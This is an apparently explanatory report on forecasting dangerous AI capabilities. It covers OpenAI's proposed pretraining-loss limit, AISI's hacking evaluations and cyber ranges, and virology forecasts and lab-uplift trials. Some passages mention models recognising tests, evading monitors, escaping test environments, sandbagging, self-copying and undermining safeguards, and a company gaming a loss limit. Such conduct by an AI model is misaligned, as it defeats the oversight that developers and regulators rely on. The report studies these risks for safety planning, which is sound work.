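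| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Model given open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
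| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The steps are small, but they add up over a long text. The difference of 0.15 per token between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 comes to 15 over 100 tokens, so the later model would typically give the correct 100 tokens a probability about 3 million times higher (e^15).

The size of a step also depends on the floor, which Pachocki says nobody knows. If the floor were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would remove almost half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.2, only about a fifth. He expects progress to look slower near the floor while each small gain brings a larger increase in intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) similarly compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence, but not linearly.

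### Abilities nobody predicted

Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these losses. He expects further abilities to appear at losses of 0.68–0.70, but OpenAI can't name them and may not be testing for them. The last column of the table therefore records what OpenAI found afterwards.

The record is also short, with a few milestones from one company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, doesn't doubt Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but questions whether lower loss caused them. Many things about the models were improving over the same period, so a correlation between loss and ability is expected.

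Loss on code may be a particularly poor guide to biological danger. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off the chart because, given their training data, their ability to predict code is weak evidence of their general ability. Similarly, a developer could make a new model much more useful to someone building a biological weapon by adding laboratory manuals to its training data, and this would have little effect on its loss on code.

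The chart is more informative about the pace of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, going from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 would take five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

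A trend over time is less dependable than the curve OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss, because the trend also depends on how much companies spend and what their researchers discover. Someone who extended the old line at the end of 2025 would have expected a fall of 0.15 to take almost seven years. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. He thinks AI systems could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027, which would change the trend again.

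### A limit that needs no forecast of the danger

In a simple version of the proposal, developers might agree on a test set and a first limit, say a loss of 0.70. Before a large run, each developer would predict the final loss from its pilot models. It would go ahead if the prediction was above 0.70 and, if it was below, wait until the industry had reached an agreed safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects today's auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, partly because models will get better at recognising tests.

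This avoids three of the five premises in the argument for forecasting. The developer doesn't have to predict task performance, find tests that track the danger, or choose the right capabilities to test. It mainly has to predict loss, which is what scaling laws predict best. Pachocki adds that benchmarks become less informative as models improve, since GPT-4 had largely saturated the ones used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, whereas loss should stay informative.

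A limit on loss could also work better than one on training compute, because better methods let developers train stronger models with the same compute. Anthropic has disclosed that it used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier. That figure is less than three times what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model in 2024.

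However, the proposal also assumes that models with a loss above the limit are safe enough to build. It also does little to help a developer prepare safeguards. If the only forecast is that the next model will reach a loss of 0.70, the developer doesn't know whether it needs better defences against hackers or stricter controls on biological information.

PYMNTS points out that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. According to David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), three OpenAI employees responded to early criticism by saying that the company wasn't making a specific proposal.

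### Gains that loss misses

Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, pressed this objection on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

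Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, much like a chess rating. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay, gives the figures.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
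| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

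Anthropic's index includes internal benchmarks that outsiders can't check, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation. But the public data support the same point. Epoch AI finds that the best overall score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

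Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A low loss is therefore a reason to expect a strong model, but a model with a higher loss may also be strong, so loss doesn't reliably give developers the upper bound they need for safety.

Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the pause in scaling up pretraining: companies didn't have enough chips for much larger runs, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Several developers added their precautionary safeguards against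 biological and chemical weapons in 2025, during this pause. A limit set just below GPT-4.5's loss would not have delayed any of OpenAI's models in that period.

One reply is that post-training may eventually need better pretrained models to build on, in which case a limit on loss would slow it down too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are unsure. They think existing pretrained models may be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build even smarter systems despite the limit. But they see this as a reason to add other limits rather than reject the one on loss, and Pachocki did propose basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements".

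Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with unintended goals. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Models with more pretraining also did better on Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. These scores support Kaplan's worry only weakly because, as he says, models' growing awareness of tests complicates the result.

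He also concedes that there is a case for limiting loss, because better pretrained models can do more reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Kaplan hopes that developers can still catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, by making the separate monitoring models more capable too.

### Comparing losses between companies

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models assign the same probability to a 100-character passage, so each has a total loss of 20. If the first company's tokenizer splits the passage into 20 tokens and the second's splits it into 25, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. Only the second model seems close to a limit of 0.70, even though both predict the passage equally well.

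Manheim points out that this would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. OpenAI's employees replied that adjusting for the difference isn't hard. One way is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which gives the same result for both models in the example.

Microsoft has shown that different labs' losses can be compared directly. Mowshowitz quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who reported a loss of 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft used OpenAI's own test set, with permission, and the same tokenizer. Suleyman called this access a special case and said comparisons across labs would need other test sets. Anthropic measured its loss curve on its own data and in its own units, so only the curve's shape can be compared with OpenAI's. Larsen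 and colleagues think an independent organisation could fairly easily make a shared test set.

Tokenizers may even distort the comparison among OpenAI's models, since the company switched to one with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 even if it predicted the code equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, some of the flat stretch could hide real progress, though the switch wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the chart's shape could be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that there is little held-out data.

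### Raising the loss without weakening the model

Even without tokenizer problems or cheating, the model with the lower loss isn't always more accurate, because loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose two models answer questions with two options. The first is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 70%. Its average loss is 0.44. The second is right 95% of the time. It gives the correct answer a probability of 99% when it is right, but only 0.01% when it is wrong. Its average loss is 0.47, which is higher than the first model's even though it is more accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model has the lower loss only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify the extra confidence.

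According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind have given a similar warning that a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Google doesn't seem to have published a loss curve or a formal reply to the proposal.

A company could get around a limit based on loss by raising a model's loss without making it less capable. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite if one appears in the test set, yet it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to train a model to put half of its probability on a meaningless token. That adds 0.69 to its loss, so a model at 0.76 would have a loss of 1.45, worse than GPT-3.5. The company could then recover the original model by ignoring the meaningless token.

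Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code, or briefly train the model further to see whether its loss drops. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch blatant cases, but think the problem is harder when a company has an ordinary reason for a change that raises loss, such as training the model to predict several tokens at once. Manheim thinks loss would still be harder to manipulate than most other measures.

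A limit could hold back models while companies kept discovering better ways to pretrain. If a company then broke the agreement or a rival stole the discoveries, capabilities could jump in a short time. Larsen and colleagues would therefore like to limit research on pretraining methods as well. They still support a limit on models alone, because the delay would be worthwhile unless the harm from the later jump outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

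### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would keep publishing loss but wouldn't base a limit on it alone. He proposes also tracking a model's general capability after post-training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These measures would have shown the difference between GPT-4o and o3, and testing whether a model can evade monitoring is a direct test of a danger.

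But a developer can measure a model's final capability and its ability to evade monitors only after training it. Kaplan's proposal partly allows for this by having companies wait after training before using a frontier-advancing model to develop its successors. That could limit what the model does inside the company, but the company would already have built it. A limit on loss could stop a run before it starts, although it would have let OpenAI go from GPT-4o to o3 without a pause.

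## How forecasts of cyber and biological capability turned out

Several organisations have tried to predict dangerous capabilities, mostly in hacking and biology, even though a limit on loss would spare developers from having to. Most of their public forecasts extend a trend over calendar time or pool expert judgement, and don't use training compute. One reason is that developers no longer disclose the compute used to train most frontier models, so outsiders have release dates and test scores but can't fit a scaling law.

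A trend over time predicts how good the best model will be on a given date. It reflects everything that improves models, including post-training and better elicitation. But a developer can't use it to predict what its own planned run will produce, or how the result would change with half the compute. The record of these forecasts is therefore only indirect evidence about scaling laws. It is better evidence about whether anyone can predict dangerous capabilities, and whether test results reflect the actual danger.

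### Time horizons for hacking

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, tracks their hacking ability using self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting security weaknesses. It timed human experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates of how long the rest would take. A model's time horizon is the length of exercise, measured in expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed 80% of the time on similar exercises that take an expert 16 minutes.

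AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Forecasts based on the two estimates diverge quickly. In a year, a hypothetical model's one-hour horizon would grow to about 2.8 hours under the first estimate and 5.9 hours under the second.

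| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 34 hours |

AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both substantially exceeded the two trends. It couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI had warned that its curve isn't a prediction, so this wasn't strictly a failed forecast. But a planner who extended the November curve would have prepared for hacking ability to grow about threefold in a year. Within three months, they would have had to raise that estimate to sixfold a year, and later raise it again.

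The February estimate had looked solid. With any one model left out, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software tasks by the evaluation organisation METR. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. These checks all measure how well a curve fits past models, so they couldn't have shown that the next ones would depart from it.

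The new models also came close to the limit of what AISI's exercises can measure. Only six exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When a model solves nearly everything, testers can estimate a minimum horizon but not a maximum. AISI could calculate horizons only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, and it acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do.

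### Simulated attacks on a network

AISI also runs longer tests called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated company network. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack that starts inside a small network with few defences. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 out of 10.

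If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, raising a model's success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double its chance of completing the attack, from 30% to 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry them, so these figures are only illustrative. Ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. AISI also records the average number of steps completed, so it can see progress before any model completes the attack.

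The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 out of 10 attempts. The earlier version had not completed it. A trend with one result per model release could miss such an improvement.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login details, and must gain control of the company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time, so a forecaster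 who had only its results would have had no trend to extend.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said the test had been expected to last until the following year. AISI announced the result in December, so that informal forecast may have been wrong by only a few weeks. But forecasters usually need to know more than whether a test will last until a given date, and AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down.

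Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The run used about 29 times as many tokens as AISI allows in its time-horizon exercises, so results under that limit would be a poor guide to an attack of this kind. The models also did things AISI hadn't seen in its earlier ranges, such as designing experiments to learn how a protected service worked and building their own tools.

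The result is limited evidence of real danger. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI considers the result a minimum, since a larger budget or a human helper could improve it.

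### Forecasts for AI agents

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well AI agents would do in January 2026 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software; Cybench, a set of hacking exercises; and RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning.

They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings by release date on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. This line predicts the best model's rating on a future date. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. The method is similar to Meta's for Llama 3, with release date in place of compute and rating in place of loss.

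Before making the forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues tried several methods on 38 older models and six other benchmarks. When they first predicted a model's rating and then used it to predict the benchmark score, the typical error was 9.5 percentage points starting from release dates and 19.7 starting from training compute. When they predicted scores directly, compute did slightly better, with an error of 11.9 points against 12.5 for release dates. The models came from many developers, whose methods improved over time, so the comparison doesn't test a scaling law within one family. They also note that some of the test periods were only two months long.

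They made separate forecasts for agents with simple software around the model (low elicitation) and for the best publicly known setups (high elicitation).

| Benchmark | January 2026, low elicitation | January 2026, high elicitation | Date for a strong result (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
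| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume high elicitation. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as the last of its selected SWE-bench Verified milestones before the forecast date. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for it, about six points below the high-elicitation forecast. This is a good result for a forecast made eleven months ahead. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, but this one was too high. Like OpenAI's law for pass rates, the S-shaped curve does not account for faulty test questions, which may have contributed to the error.

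The forecaster's assumption about elicitation mattered more than this error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench Verified problems with the simple software and 62.2% with the best public setup. The low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was 33 points below the high-elicitation forecast, and it predicted a 90% score almost two years later. A safety planner would need the higher forecast, since an attacker can use the best setup available.

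The Cybench forecast was probably too slow. AISI's exercises differ from Cybench, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nearly saturated the hardest of them by May 2026, seven months before the date forecast for 90% on Cybench. Even if the RE-Bench forecast proves accurate, it is hard to plan around because its range for reaching the expert level spans almost eight years.

### When AI would match virologists

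In biology, forecasters have relied more on expert judgement. In its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records when AI would reach certain abilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already matched the best team as of April 2025, within months of the survey.

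An error of at least five years over such a short period suggests that the participants misjudged existing models as well as future progress. Cai (2025) reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that an earlier model, GPT-4o, had already matched the median virologist. This is a lower standard than matching the best team, but it suggests that AI was closer to that level than most participants thought. A developer could have avoided much of this error by giving its current model the test before asking anyone to forecast how the next one would perform.

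The test's expert baseline is also low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the questions that don't require images, so a model can do better than a typical expert and still get most of them wrong. The report also notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

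The participants nevertheless thought that a model's score would matter a great deal. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team on the test. A model had already done so, so a reader could take 1.5% as the experts' estimate of the actual risk, provided that a high score means AI would help someone do the laboratory work.

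### What novices did in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The AI group could use o3, the model that had matched the best virologists, and other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' safety classifiers, which can block dangerous requests, were off.

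Over eight weeks, participants tried tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or technical help, and had to choose the right materials themselves.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8% against 55.3%, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

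Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models' good test scores didn't bring a clearer benefit. Experts write the test questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Poor elicitation may have contributed too, as 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells.

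The trial can't rule out a substantial benefit, because few people in either group finished. The researchers had chosen the number of participants by assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12% with AI.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 recorded steps. As with hacking exercises, measuring individual steps showed progress that the overall success rate did not.

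The trial is weaker evidence about people with more skill, more time or better tools. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues caution against using the trial to estimate the worst case, and biological AI tools have improved since 2025.

### Errors in both directions

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked people to predict the trial's result before it was known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

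| Success on all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. Virologists were the furthest off, mainly because they expected novices to do well even without AI. Their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, close to the 1.4-fold increase that Hong and colleagues later estimated for a typical task. The medians across all forecasters imply that the rate would more than double. The virologists' closer match may be a coincidence, since there were only 17 of them and the estimate is so uncertain, but a forecaster can judge AI's effect well while misjudging how hard the work is.

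Forecasts of test scores tended to be too slow, and the virology forecast was off by at least five years. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was an exception and was slightly too fast. The forecast of what novices could do in the laboratory with AI was much too high. A developer can't correct both errors by assuming that capabilities will always arrive sooner than experts expect, because that would have improved the virology forecast but made the laboratory forecast worse.

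The gap between scores and practical danger may be smaller for hacking than for biology, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself, while a novice in the laboratory trial had to do the work by hand. Zero Energy required a model to take control of an entire network, which is much closer to the harm than answering questions about virology. But the test had no human defenders, so there is still a gap that it can't measure.

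After learning the trial's result, respondents who took a second survey lowered their median estimate of the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% if a repeat found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.

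## How labs choose which capabilities to track and forecast

The hacking and virology forecasts covered abilities that somebody had already picked as worth forecasting. A developer chooses separately which capabilities to worry about, which to measure, and which to try to predict before training. A company that publishes a list of dangerous capabilities and tests its models for them has made the first two choices, but it may not have chosen any to predict.

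| Choice | Question | What would justify the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Could this ability lead to severe harm? | A threat model, which is an account of how the harm could come about |
| Measure | Can a test show whether a model has the ability? | Evidence that the score goes with success at the real task |
| Predict | Do smaller or earlier models show what the next one will do? | Accurate forecasts for models whose results are already known |

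OpenAI's choices show that the capabilities a lab can predict, test and worry about may differ. It predicted GPT-4's pass rate on short Python programs, which it could do because smaller models could already write some of them, but nobody feared that ability. It worries about nuclear weapons but can't fully test whether a model would help someone build one, because much of the necessary information is classified. It tests its leading models for hacking ability, but there seems to be no public forecast of that ability made before a training run.

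People are unlikely to build a test for a capability that nobody worries about, and without a test, forecasters have no scores to extrapolate.

### OpenAI's first framework

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI tracked four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included surviving without human help and doing AI research. OpenAI wrote that it had looked for a "minimal set" of tripwires, meaning capabilities needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the severe harm or death of many people.

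This is a principle for choosing which risks to track, but OpenAI didn't publish the scenarios it had envisioned or show how it got from them to the four areas. OpenAI said it kept the areas separate because abilities improve at different rates, so it could act when one became dangerous even if the others had not changed, and because specialists could design tests and safeguards for their own field. It called its estimates of the risk levels speculative and expected to refine them.

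OpenAI planned to test its models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result counts as a doubling. A pilot model with 1/1,000 of the planned compute is about ten doublings from the full run, because 2^10 is 1,024. Testing at every doubling would give forecasters a useful series of scores, although an ability could still appear between the last test and the end of training.

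OpenAI also sketched possible tests, with the results left blank. In one, testers would compare how many participants found DNA suppliers that don't screen orders when using only a search engine or a search engine and GPT. In another, professionals would look for weaknesses in badly configured web servers with and without GPT's help.

OpenAI went further on prediction in this document than in its later framework. It promised research on how dangerous capabilities scale and assigned its Preparedness team to forecast changes in risk and write early warnings. But it treated all four areas alike, and didn't explain how the team would determine which capabilities it could forecast or what it would do about one that showed no trend. It came closest in a hypothetical cybersecurity scenario where staff rely on "updated scaling estimates", but it didn't specify which scores they would use, what curve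 they would fit or how uncertain the result would be.

The company described its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and asked the Preparedness team to look for unknown risks by following new research and watching for misuse. Misuse can reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for, but only once people can use the model.

### The five criteria of 2025

OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025 and explained much more clearly what it would worry about. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

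1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a path by which the capability could cause severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
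5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or there would be no feasible way to prevent it once the process had begun.

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework as one source for these criteria. Three areas met them: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed five others in what it calls Research Categories, where it plans to develop threat models and better tests:

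- acting over long periods without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test
- copying itself and surviving independently
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological threats

The criteria let outsiders argue about a particular capability. Someone who thinks OpenAI should track sandbagging, for instance, can ask which criterion sandbagging fails. But OpenAI published the criteria and the final lists without its assessments of capabilities against the criteria. It gave specific reasons for only some of its decisions. For example, it said its threat models for self-copying were not yet mature enough.

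None of the criteria concerns when a capability might arrive or whether anyone can predict it. A capability can qualify even if OpenAI expects it to take ten years and its pilot models fail every attempt.

The 2025 framework still refers to forecasts in a few places. A forecast can lead OpenAI to assess a model during development, and if a model is forecast to reach Critical, the highest threshold, it needs extra safeguards before it is finished. The company's safety advisory group can also recommend investments based on forecasts of what future models will need. OpenAI doesn't explain how to make any of these forecasts. The framework no longer includes the research on scaling trends, the monthly reports or the tests at every doubling of effective compute, and none of these removals is among the 12 changes listed in the change log.

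OpenAI may still do this work internally. It also had a reason to rethink tying tests to compute. Advances in reasoning had let it release better models more often and with less training, and a schedule based on compute could miss some of those improvements. But a company that expects capability gains from new methods has more need to explain how it forecasts those gains.

Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the changes for their clearer categories and attention to risks such as self-copying, while others were worried.

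### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in 2026

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite of its 2025 framework in August 2026, as its models approached or crossed thresholds that partly dated back to 2023. A search found no new version.

In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework behind this judgement. If OpenAI published no revision in between, its first Critical model arrived before the expected update. That would be a failure of planning rather than of a published forecast, but an early and accurate forecast would have made the deadline easier to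 meet.

It is also unclear who now does the forecasting that OpenAI assigned to its Preparedness team in 2023. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Karnofsky's criteria

Before OpenAI published its five criteria, Holden Karnofsky looked at early proposals for capability thresholds, which he calls tripwires, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He wrote that most of the proposals came from AI companies, "with little explanation of how they were arrived at". At the time, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed frameworks.

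He didn't mean this as a criticism. The companies also had to build tests, choose safeguards and decide who would act on the results. He argued that researching all of this thoroughly before publishing could have taken years, while AI kept improving. He preferred that the companies publish educated guesses and revise them later.

Karnofsky then proposed criteria of his own, which overlap with OpenAI's only in part.

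| Subject | OpenAI, 2025 | Karnofsky, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Path to harm | A plausible causal path | A plausible threat model |
| Size of harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A real chance of over $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of over $10 billion |
| Comparison with today | Impossible with the tools of about 2021 | Adds to the risks society already faces |
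| Testing | Tests can closely track the danger | The description can guide the design of a decisive test |
| Speed of harm | Immediate or impossible to remedy | – |
| Safeguards | – | Reducing the risk could be difficult |
| Timing | – | The capability might emerge relatively soon |

Only the criterion in the last row, Karnofsky's, requires a forecast. A developer applying it has to judge whether its next few models might have the capability, and the criterion includes no method for doing so. Still, a developer that used it would have to write down an expected date for everything on its list, and others could later check those dates.

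His testing criterion is also less demanding than OpenAI's. He suggests pairing every tripwire with a limit eval, the hardest test that a developer could in principle run and use for an important decision. For biological weapons, the AI might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making one. Such a test would be slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use cheaper tests, designed so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

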